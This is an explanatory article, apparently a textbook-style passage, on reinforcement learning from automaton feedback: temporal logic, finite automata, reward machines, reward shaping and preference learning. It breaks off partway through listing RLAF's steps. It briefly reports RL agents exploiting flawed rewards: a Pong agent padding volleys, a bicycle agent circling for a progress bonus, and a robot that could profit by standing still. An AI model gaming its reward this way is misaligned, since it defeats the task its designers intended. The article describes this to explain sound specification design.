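# Reinforcement learning from automaton feedback: formal specifications in place of human preference labels

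## Human preference labels, temporal logic and automata

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. When nobody can write down a suitable reward, developers often ask people to compare examples of the agent's behaviour and then fit a reward function to the answers. Reinforcement learning from automaton feedback is a group of methods that replace those people with a finite automaton, a small abstract machine derived from a written specification of the task. The automaton reads the record of a run step by step and ends in a state that shows whether the run met the specification.

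The automaton can supply either a reward directly or a preference between two runs. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) named the approach in *RLAF*. In their method, the automaton ranks runs and the agent trains on a reward function learned from the rankings. Preference learning and automata both predate the name. Preference learning developed in machine learning, with people as the judges, while the automata come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs against logical specifications.

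### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function that gives a number at each step. The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case a table with one action for each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in all or part of a run.

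The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

An example in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) shows the effect of discounting. The world has two states, one where a fact p is false and one where it is true. From the first state, action a makes p true with probability 0.1 and action b with probability 0.5. The agent receives a reward only the first time p is true. If that reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, always choosing b has a value of about 0.82 and always choosing a has a value of about 0.47. The agent eventually receives the reward under either policy, so the values differ only because later rewards are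 discounted more.

### Learning a reward from human comparisons

Somebody has to supply the reward function. For a robot that scrambles eggs there is no obvious formula over the robot's sensors, though most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on that ability. Three processes run side by side:

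- The agent acts in its environment and improves its policy against the current estimate of the reward.
- The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who prefers one, calls them equally good or declares them incomparable.
- A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its estimate of the reward to fit all the answers so far.

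Each answer is a preference label, a statement that one trajectory is better than another. To learn from such labels the reward model needs a link between rewards and choices. Write R₁ for the sum of the estimated rewards over clip 1 and R₂ for the same sum over clip 2. The method assumes that

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = σ(R₁ − R₂),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise comparisons; chess ratings rest on a similar idea. When the two sums are equal the predicted probability is one half. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

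Training minimises the cross-entropy between predictions and answers, which for a clear preference is −log σ(R_preferred − R_other). If the model gives a clip a 0.73 probability of being preferred, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses that clip and 1.31 when they choose the other. The loss depends only on the difference R₁ − R₂, so adding a constant to every reward does not change it when the clips are of equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to zero mean and constant spread before the agent trained on them. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which turns the prediction into 0.9·σ(R₁ − R₂) + 0.05. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, which limits the loss from a single labelling mistake.

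With 700 human labels per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks, although the agent never saw the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels each, were more mixed. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. It's hard to see how one would write a reward function for backflips by hand.

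Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed only 30 minutes to five hours of human time. In 2017, the researchers estimated that the labour for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

Human labels had drawbacks that were perhaps more serious than their price. On most of the Atari games, they worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of error-free labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer error-free labels. The researchers suspected that this was due to mistakes, disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace at which contractors worked. The judges also have to stay available while the agent learns. When the reward model was trained only on comparisons from the start of training, it captured only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited what was missing. In Pong, the agent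 sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played very long volleys.

The error-free labels came from a control in which Christiano and colleagues used a program, the "synthetic oracle", to choose whichever clip had earned more of the game's real reward. Automaton feedback also uses a program to provide labels, but the program works from a logical specification, for tasks where there is no real reward to look up. The 2017 results give a reason for caution about replacing human labels with a program's. On one robot task, human labels clearly beat the oracle's, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a useful hint. In the driving game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, which helped the agent more than the game's own score did. A program that applies a fixed rule will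 add no such hints unless somebody writes them into the rule.

### Rewards that depend on history

The reward models in those experiments used only recent input, which was the current observation and action for the robots and the last four observations for Atari. Christiano and colleagues mention a recurrent network, which could process the whole sequence, as an option for other settings. Using only recent input does little harm for a backflip, but it matters for tasks in which the worth of an action depends on something that happened much earlier.

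A reward that depends on the history of the run is non-Markovian. The standard example comes from *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996), where an office robot is rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it beforehand, perhaps within the last k steps. If the state records only the current delivery, the same state and action should earn a reward on some occasions but not on others. Other examples in the literature include closing a door after opening it, entering a restricted area only with permission, and making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

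An agent that treats such a reward as Markovian learns the wrong behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2020) write that the coffee robot will probably learn either never to make coffee or always to make it, depending on how often people ask and how costly coffee is to make. The robot cannot tell histories with a request from those without one, so it learns whichever behavior is better on average.

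Adding the missing history to the state makes the reward Markovian again. In the two-state example above, the reward comes only the first time p is true, but the state "p is true" does not record whether p was true before. An extra bit that records this turns the two states into four, and only the state "p is true and was never true before" gives a reward. The transition probabilities between the original states do not change. An optimal policy for the enlarged MDP is also optimal for the original problem when policies may depend on the history.

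Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state records, and a designer could in principle always add the right variables by hand. Bacchus and colleagues point out that this takes considerable cleverness, especially if the enlarged state space is to stay small. Keeping it small is not always possible, because a reward for "f was true exactly k steps ago" requires k bits of memory, and ten bits multiply the number of states by up to 1,024. It would help to have a compact language for describing histories and a procedure that works out how much of the history to remember.

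### Temporal logic

The language's vocabulary consists of atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state. A labelling function L, in practice a program or a trained classifier, takes a state and returns the set of atomic propositions that are true in it. Applying L to each state turns a trajectory into a sequence of sets of propositions. Everything that follows uses only this sequence, so a specification cannot refer to anything the labelling function leaves out.

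Suppose a robot on a grid of squares must fetch a key, then open a chest, and never touch fire. The state records only the robot's position. Three propositions are enough to describe the task: *key* is true when the robot is on the key's square, where it picks up the key; *chest* is true when it is at the chest; and *fire* is true when it is on a burning square. We assume that *key* and *chest* never become true in the same step.

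Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, combines such propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators that refer to time. For runs that end, De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the operators these meanings:

| Formula | Reading | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
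| X φ | next φ | step i is not the last step, and φ is true at step i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at step i or at some later step of the run |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at step i and at every later step until the run ends |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step j, with j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to j − 1 |

The robot's task is then

F(key ∧ F chest) ∧ G ¬fire.

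In the first part, "F chest" is true at any moment from which the robot will still reach the chest. "key ∧ F chest" is true when the robot is at the key and will still reach the chest, and the outer F means that such a moment must occur. Visiting the chest before the key doesn't count towards this requirement, but doesn't violate it either. The second part forbids fire at every step, including steps after the chest is open. A specification, such as this formula or an automaton that expresses the same condition, defines which sequences of propositions are acceptable.

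Pnueli's logic originally described infinite runs, and some formulas mean something quite different over finite ones. Over an infinite run, G F φ means that φ is true infinitely often, as when a robot must keep visiting a charging station, and F G φ means that φ eventually becomes true and stays true forever. Over a finite run, both formulas mean only that φ is true at the last step. G(request → F coffee), "every request is followed by coffee", is still useful over finite runs, but the coffee has to come before the run ends.

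The difference also affects when a formula can be judged. On the infinite reading, a finite record can refute G ¬fire but never confirm it, because the robot might still walk into the fire later. On the finite reading, we know whether the formula is true by the end of the episode. The finite reading fits the key–chest–fire task because the task has a natural end. Tasks without an end need a different kind of automaton, such as a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

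### The automaton and the product MDP

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set Q of states, a starting state q₀, an alphabet of symbols, a transition function δ and a set of accepting states. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moving from state q to state δ(q, x) when it reads symbol x. It accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. Here each symbol is the set of propositions that the labelling function returns for one step.

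Four states are enough for the robot's task:

| Current state | What it records | Reads none of the three | Reads *key* | Reads *chest* | Reads *fire*, alone or with another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | no key yet | q₀ | q₁ | q₀ | q₃ |
| q₁ | key fetched, chest still to come | q₁ | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₂ (accepting) | key, then chest, no fire | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₃ | fire touched | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

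The assumption about *key* and *chest* keeps the table this small. Because F includes the present moment, a step in which both were true would immediately satisfy the first half of the formula, and the table would need another column for that case.

Now run two trajectories through it. They differ only at the third step.

| Step | Good trajectory: label | State after reading | Bad trajectory: label | State after reading |
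|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | q₀ | none | q₀ |
| 2 | *key* | q₁ | *key* | q₁ |
| 3 | none | q₁ | *fire* | q₃ |
| 4 | *chest* | q₂ | *chest* | q₃ |

The DFA accepts the good trajectory and rejects the bad one. Both end on the same square, with the robot at the chest and the key fetched, so a reward based only on the robot's position would be the same for both endings. The automaton's state also distinguishes two kinds of rejection, which an accept-or-reject verdict does not. A run that stops in q₁ could still have succeeded with more steps, while a run in q₃ will be rejected however it continues.

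An algorithm can build such tables from a formula. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) describe the standard method in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*. The first step turns the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible moves on the same symbol and can be exponentially larger than the formula. The second step makes the automaton deterministic, which can increase its size exponentially again, and the third reduces it to the unique smallest equivalent DFA. The worst case is therefore doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Brafman and colleagues report that the DFA is usually of manageable size. Some DFAs have no equivalent LTL formula over finite runs. For example, a DFA can check that a run has an even number of steps, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that no such formula can.

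The automaton's state holds the piece of history that the robot's own state lacks. Combining the two gives the product MDP, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. When the robot takes action a in (s, q), the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability T(s′ | s, a), and the automaton moves to δ(q, L(s′)). The automaton's move is deterministic, so the agent can track q itself. Under this convention, which Alinejad and colleagues use, the automaton reads each state's label on arrival and so doesn't read the label of the starting state. This makes no difference as long as the robot starts on an empty square.

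For a grid of 100 squares, the product has at most 400 states. A reward for completing the task is Markovian in the product because it depends on whether the latest move took the automaton into q₂, so standard learning algorithms apply unchanged. The product also lets the policy depend on the automaton's state. Suppose the key is at the left end of a corridor and the chest is at the right end. In the middle of the corridor, the correct action is "left" while the automaton is in q₀ and "right" once it is in q₁, so a policy based on the square alone cannot be correct in both cases.

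### From rewarded formulas to automatic preferences

Most of these methods come from research on planning, where the probabilities of the MDP are known in advance. Bacchus and colleagues attached numbers to temporal formulas and gave the agent, at each step, the sum of the numbers whose formulas were true of the history so far. They used a version of LTL that looks backwards, with operators such as "previously" and "since", because they reasoned that a reward should depend only on what has already happened. Their algorithm works out what must have been true one step ago for a formula to be true now, and repeats this back through the run to find which facts the enlarged state has to carry. Thiébaux and colleagues later wrote what they describe as the first reported implementation of such methods. Theirs uses a forward-looking logic with a special symbol for "the reward is received now", and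 it constructs enlarged states only when the search for a plan reaches them.

De Giacomo and Vardi's paper on temporal logic over finite runs appeared in 2013. Brafman and colleagues built on it with a richer logic that is as expressive as finite automata. They gave each rewarded formula its own DFA, so a designer can add a new reward without redoing the old ones. From 2018, reward machines, which are finite automata whose transitions output numeric rewards, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Gaon and Brafman then dropped the assumption that the agent is told the reward rule. Their agent collects runs that earned the reward and runs that did not, infers a DFA from them, and adds the DFA's state to the MDP.

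In all of this work, a formula or an automaton leads to a numerical reward that somebody chose or the environment supplied. Alinejad and colleagues object that even with a formal specification, choosing suitable numbers takes calibration, and badly chosen ones cause unintended behaviour. They therefore use the DFA only to rank pairs of trajectories by how close each comes to meeting the specification, and learn a reward function from those comparisons. This combines the planning tradition with the preference learning of 2017. Meanwhile, *Do It for HER* (2026) extends reward specification to first-order temporal logic, in which formulas can also quantify over objects.

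With automaton feedback, people no longer have to compare trajectories, and another thousand preference labels take only computing time. Alinejad and colleagues call their method "human-independent", which is a fair description of the learning loop, but they grant that a DFA needs initial domain knowledge. Somebody still has to choose the relevant propositions and write the specification, and people make mistakes in temporal logic. Somebody also has to supply the labelling function. In a grid, it is a lookup table. For a robot with a camera, it is a classifier that may miss a small flame. If it does, the automaton reads an empty label at step 3, moves to q₂ and accepts the bad trajectory.

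## Computing a reward directly from an automaton

The simplest way to train the robot on the key–chest–fire task is to give it a reward of 1 when the automaton enters q₂ and 0 at every other step. Before 2018, researchers commonly used this reward with a standard learning algorithm on the product MDP. However, the reward is very sparse. Whatever policy the robot follows, it receives only zeros until it happens to reach the key and then the chest without touching fire.

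### Reward machines

Somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. On that reasoning, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the reward machine. In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues define it by five components:

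- a finite set U of states
- a starting state u₀
- a set of terminal states, which end the episode and which a never-ending task can do without
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next state when the machine is in state u and σ is the set of propositions that are true at this step
- a reward function δᵣ.

In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ(u, σ) is a number. In a general reward machine, δᵣ(u) is a reward function over environment states and actions, so the machine's current state determines which reward function applies. The general kind is necessary, for example, when the reward penalizes large forces in a robot's joints, because a force is not a yes-or-no proposition.

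A simple reward machine is enough for the key–chest–fire task. Its ordinary states are q₀ and q₁, its terminal states are q₂ and q₃, and δᵣ is 1 on the move from q₁ to q₂ and 0 everywhere else. The episode now ends when the robot opens the chest, so the robot has no later steps in which to touch fire.

A reward machine can also give different rewards for different achievements, or a reward for every lap of a loop. One state is enough to express any Markovian reward. With more states, the reward can depend on history as long as regular expressions (patterns that a finite automaton can recognise) can distinguish the relevant histories. A reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits to a square, because it has only finitely many states in which to keep the count.

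### Updating every machine state from one step

The agent can learn on the product MDP with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates v(s, q, a). Each entry estimates the discounted return from taking action a in environment state s and machine state q, and acting optimally afterwards. When a step leads to (s′, q′) and pays r, the algorithm moves the entry a fraction α of the way towards

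r + γ · max over a′ of v(s′, q′, a′),

or towards r alone if the step ended the episode.

Ordinary Q-learning updates one Q-table entry per step. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), a method by Toro Icarte and colleagues, performs one update per step for each machine state. The environment moves from s to s′ with the same probability whatever state the machine is in, and the machine's rules are known, so the agent can compute the reward and next machine state that the same step would have produced from any other machine state.

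Suppose that the robot has no key yet and steps right from square s onto the chest's square c:

| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | Value to move towards, with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (what happened) | 0 | q₀ | 0.9 × the best estimate at (c, q₀) |
| q₁ (counterfactual) | 1 | q₂, end of episode | 1 |

If all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5, the estimate for "right" in (s, q₁) immediately rises to 0.5, although the robot has never held the key. By the time it finds the key, it may already have good estimates for the way to the chest. If the environment's state recorded whether the robot was carrying the key, the counterfactual update would not help here, because it would describe a situation that never occurs, in which the machine is in q₁ but the robot has no key.

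The counterfactual experiences follow the environment's true transition probabilities, so the usual convergence proof for Q-learning still applies. With a table of estimates, CRM converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The underlying algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from experience that its current policy did not generate. The 2018 version of the method, Q-learning for reward machines, kept a separate table for each machine state and made the same updates as CRM.

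The clearest demonstration is a test on HalfCheetah, a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. In each episode, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between points A and B as many times as possible. The reward machine gave a reward of 1,000 for each lap and subtracted a small penalty for large joint forces. Toro Icarte and colleagues used DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous control, as the base learner and averaged results over 20 runs. With counterfactual updates, the robot completed nine laps per episode by the end of training. Without them, DDPG on the product MDP was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

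They also tried a hierarchical method, which trains a separate policy for each move between machine states and another policy to choose among them. It completed about six laps. Each of its policies earned a bonus for reaching the next point as soon as possible, so the robot arrived at full speed and overshot before it could turn. CRM learned to brake in advance.

But CRM's advantage depends on the task. In the HalfCheetah test, the robot often reached A while trying to reach B, which gave the counterfactual updates useful experience. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed a second task where this doesn't happen. The robot had to run past a series of points to a distant one, with a reward only at the end. The hierarchical method reached the distant point in fewer than 90 steps. CRM took 120 steps in some runs and was unreliable overall.

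The extra updates also increase computing time. On a single task in a small office grid, Q-learning took 2.5 seconds and CRM took 11.9. On ten crafting tasks learned together in a grid modelled on Minecraft, Q-learning took 1.3 minutes and CRM took 49, though Q-learning performed very poorly there. The extra computation is worthwhile when steps in the environment are slow or expensive, as they are for a physical robot, but less obviously so in a fast simulator.

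### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Counterfactual updates do not change the rewards, so the robot still receives nothing until it opens the chest. Adding small rewards for progress without care can make a different behaviour optimal. If the machine gave 0.2 for every step with the key in hand, then with γ = 0.9 and no time limit, the robot could collect 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + … = 2 by standing still forever, but opening the chest gives only 1. In a case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its goal, and learned to ride in a loop to collect the bonus repeatedly.

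Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that such payments should take. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives a number to each state, and adds

γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

to the reward at every step. Whatever the potential, this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the rewards, any other kind of change may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the MDP.

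With a reward machine the potential can depend on the machine's state alone. In the key–chest–fire task, let γ = 0.9, Φ(q₀) = 0 and Φ(q₁) = 0.5, with potential 0 at the end of the episode, however it ends. The payments are then:

| Event | Move | Original reward | Added term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot wanders without the key | q₀ → q₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot takes the key | q₀ → q₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 | 0.45 |
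| Robot holds the key | q₁ → q₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Robot opens the chest | q₁ → q₂ | 1 | 0 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot touches fire with the key | q₁ → q₃ | 0 | 0 − 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Robot touches fire without the key | q₀ → q₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot now receives a payment as soon as it takes the key. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel. Take the good trajectory from before, with an empty square, the key, another empty square and then the chest. Its shaped return is

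0 + 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.81 × (−0.05) + 0.729 × 0.5 = 0.729,

and its original return is 0.729 × 1, the same number. If the robot touches fire at the third step instead, the shaped return is 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.81 × 0.5 = 0, again the same as without shaping. The cancellation is general. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts exactly that amount. Over T steps, only γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start) is left, and if the final potential is 0, this is the same constant for every trajectory from the same start.

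This is why the potential at the end has to be 0 even when time runs out. If the episode stopped after the third step with Φ still at 0.5, the robot would keep 0.729 × 0.5, or about 0.36, just for holding the key. A designer also can't give the fire state a lower final potential than the chest state, because the difference would no longer cancel and would be a real penalty for fire.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner with unshaped rewards whose initial estimates include the potential. In the example, the robot could start with an estimate of 0.5 for every action in q₁. The first time it took the key, the update would move its estimate towards 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which equals the shaped reward. A potential can therefore be seen as a first guess about how good each state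 is, and that guess can make learning faster or slower.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically. They treat the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can make any proposition true at will, find the best achievable return v*(u) from each machine state, and set Φ to −v*(u). The minus sign produces some odd-looking rewards. In their example, the agent has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. With γ = 0.9, it receives 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step with it. It receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee and 1.0 for breaking one afterward. The optimal policy is still the right one, because an agent that avoids the decorations collects just as much from the per-step rewards over time. Early in training, though, the agent receives a large immediate reward for a mistake.

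In the experiments, shaping helped both Q-learning and CRM on grids. It did not help in continuous environments, and it made every method worse when one network had to learn ten ball-touching tasks in a simulated box. The theorem guarantees that shaping does not change the optimal policy, but not that a neural network will find that policy sooner, or at all.

### Tasks without an end

A robot that must keep returning to a charging station and never touch fire has no final success to reward. Its formula is G F charge ∧ G ¬fire, evaluated over infinite runs. In a Büchi automaton for this formula, a run is accepted if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. Here, those are the transitions taken when the robot charges and has never touched fire.

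Giving the robot a reward of 1 for each accepting transition encourages frequent visits, but the formula requires only that the visits never stop. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. The first is certain to take an accepting transition every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the second takes one at every step; otherwise it never takes any. The first policy averages a reward of 0.1 per step and the second 0.5, so a learner that maximises average reward will choose the second and violate the specification with probability 0.5.

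The first attempt to reward such formulas in reinforcement learning without a known model, *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014), had this flaw and another. It used deterministic Rabin automata because deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some LTL formulas, such as F G home ("eventually the robot stays at home forever"). A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs, each with a good set and a bad set of states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues made one reward function from each pair, with a positive reward in the good set and a negative one in the bad set, and trained a policy on each. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, training will find such a policy for at least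 one pair, given a discount factor close enough to 1 and a large enough penalty.

Hahn and colleagues refuted the claim with two small examples. The first has four cells in a square. The robot starts in one corner, the two neighbouring corners are green, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The robot must settle forever in either green cell and never enter the forbidden one. It can rest or go, and going moves it to one of the two adjacent cells at random. An easy solution is to go once, which lands the robot in a green cell, and then rest there.

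But the Rabin automaton has one pair for each green cell, and each reward function uses only one pair. Under the first pair, resting in the second green cell counts as failure, so a robot that lands there has nothing to lose by moving again, either back to the start or into the forbidden cell. If both directions have probability 1/2 and x is the robot's chance of settling in the first green cell, then x = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × x, so x = 2/3. The second pair gives the same result with the green cells exchanged. The trained robot therefore fails in a third of all runs at a task it could complete every time, and raising the penalty doesn't help. In the second example, the automaton has a single pair with an empty bad set, so there is no penalty, and the learner fails because it favors frequent rewards.

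The repair has two parts. First, Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a single acceptance condition and can still express every LTL formula. It has an initial part without accepting transitions and a fully deterministic final part, and it moves from one to the other by guessing. For F G home, the initial part is a state that loops on every input. At any step the automaton may guess that the robot will be at home from now on and jump to the final part, where every step at home is accepting and any step elsewhere makes acceptance impossible. In the product MDP, the guess becomes an extra action for the agent. A premature guess leads to rejection, so the agent can learn to delay the guess until it is able to stay at home. Not every automaton with guesses works this way, and later papers call those that do "good for MDPs".

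For the other part, the reward, Hahn and colleagues added a sink state that the agent can never leave. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before, where ζ is a number slightly below 1. The agent's objective is to reach the sink. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, however far apart they are, while a run with only k of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. The policy that accepts every ten steps now has value 1 and correctly ranks above the gamble, which has value 0.5.

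Hahn and colleagues proved that every finite MDP has a threshold above which any value of ζ gives a policy with the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. It follows from their proof that ζ is high enough if (1 − ζ) × f < δ. The term f is the largest number of accepting transitions that any policy takes, on average, before it settles into its long-run behaviour, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. For example, if f is 20 and δ is 0.1, any ζ above 0.995 is high enough. Both f and δ depend on the environment, so they are not known in advance when the environment is unknown.

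One of their tests shows how much the choice of ζ matters in practice. The agent makes a single choice between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but then leads to a place with none. The second has no accepting transitions until its end, where they continue forever. Q-learning trained for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each setting. In theory, any ζ between 0 and 1 favours the second chain, which is the correct choice. With ζ near 0, though, Q-learning rated the two chains equally good, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and satisfied the formula half the time. As ζ approached 1, the success rate rose sharply to 100%. With ζ = 0.5, twenty accepting transitions lead to the sink with probability 0.999999, which a learner that works from samples can hardly tell from 1.

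A high ζ makes rewards sparse again. At ζ = 0.9999, the agent takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the sink. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) acknowledged that the 2018 construction gives rewards very late and needs long episodes, and proposed a shaped version equivalent to a special form of discounting. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had already derived both the rewards and the discount factors from the formula.

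More recently, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) has applied average-reward learning, which does not use discounting, to tasks of this kind. Choosing the parameters is still a practical obstacle. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) calls the earlier methods with optimality guarantees impractical because they need so much experience and it is unclear how to set the parameters on which the guarantees depend. Shao offers a more sample-efficient algorithm, also with an optimality proof. Infinite-horizon LTL objectives also have a theoretical limit. Unlike reward machines, they cannot be learned to a guaranteed accuracy from a number of samples fixed in advance, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) explain in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*.

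### Rewarding degrees of satisfaction

With yes-or-no propositions, a robot that stops just short of the chest earns no more than one that never sets off. Signal temporal logic (STL) avoids this by working with measured quantities such as distances and speeds. Besides being true or false, an STL formula has a robustness value, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails, and whose size indicates by how much. The rules, as Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) give them in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, amount to the following:

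| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| measurement > b | measurement − b |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| eventually φ | the largest value of φ over the time interval |
| always φ | the smallest value of φ over the time interval |

Suppose a robot must at some point come within 1 metre of a chest. If it gets no closer than 4 metres, the robustness is 1 − 4 = −3. A closest distance of 2 metres raises it to −1. A learner can use this number as a reward even when every run so far has failed.

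The minimum can hide progress when a formula has several parts. Suppose the robot must visit both a chest and a door, and it has missed the chest by 3 metres and the door by 8. The robustness is min(−3, −8) = −8. If the robot learns to reach the chest but still misses the door by 8 metres, its reward remains −8 even though it has finished half the task. "Always" has the same effect over time: after one step too close to the fire, the value cannot recover, however careful the robot is afterwards. With "or", the maximum hides progress on whichever alternative is further from completion.

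The minimum also compares quantities that may have different units, such as a shortfall against a speed limit and one against a distance limit. If the designer measures the distance in centimetres instead of metres, its shortfall becomes 100 times larger and may determine the result, even though exactly the same runs satisfy the formula.

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, apply a similar idea to LTL over finite runs. Their labelling function gives each proposition a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and an automaton with registers tracks the minima and maxima that the formula requires. The agent gets a reward at every step based on the current value. They report that these monitors did at least as well as yes-or-no monitors in every environment, and that in some environments agents completed more of the task and converged sooner.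 The benefit should vary by environment, since graded values help only where propositions can be partly true.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues give robustness a smaller role. Halfway through an episode, the robustness of a long formula is a poor predictor of how the run will end, because the rest of the run is unknown. They recommend short formulas, evaluated over a sliding window of recent steps, and use them to detect events that move a reward machine from state to state. The reward machine tracks the order of the subtasks, so no single minimum has to cover the whole task.

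### Who chooses the numbers

All of these methods require the designer to choose some numbers. Adalat and Belardinelli attach a weight to each formula and a fixed penalty to safety violations. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues run several reward machines in parallel and take a weighted sum of their rewards. The hierarchical method of Toro Icarte and colleagues needs a bonus for the intended move between machine states and a penalty for any other. They also warn that reward machines do not generally fix badly designed rewards, although they may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time.

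The key–chest–fire task shows how much the numbers matter. Suppose that the robot has the key and can take either of two routes. The short route leads to the chest on the fourth step, but in one run out of ten that step ends in fire instead. The long route is completely safe and takes ten steps. The machine pays 1 for the chest:

| Discount factor γ | Payment for touching fire | Value of the short route | Value of the long route | Optimal choice |
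|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.39 | short |
| 0.9 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | short |
| 0.9 | −5 | 0.29 | 0.39 | long |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.91 | long |

All four rows use the same automaton, so the same runs satisfy the formula in each. Each set of rewards looks like a reasonable translation of "fetch the key, open the chest, avoid fire", yet two of them train a robot that walks into the fire in a tenth of its runs. Potential-based shaping doesn't help, because it doesn't change which policy is optimal. A designer who wanted the formula to hold as often as possible would have to know how long and how risky the routes are to see that a penalty of 1 is too small and a penalty of 5 is enough. Alinejad and colleagues object to this calibration.

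## Computing preferences from an automaton and learning a reward from them

Alinejad and colleagues designed RLAF, which they introduced in October 2025, to spare the designer this calibration. One round of the method has six steps:

1. The agent produces a batch of trajectories.
2. The automaton reads each trajectory, and the program records the automaton's state after every step.
3. A scoring rule turns that record into one number per trajectory, the automaton score.
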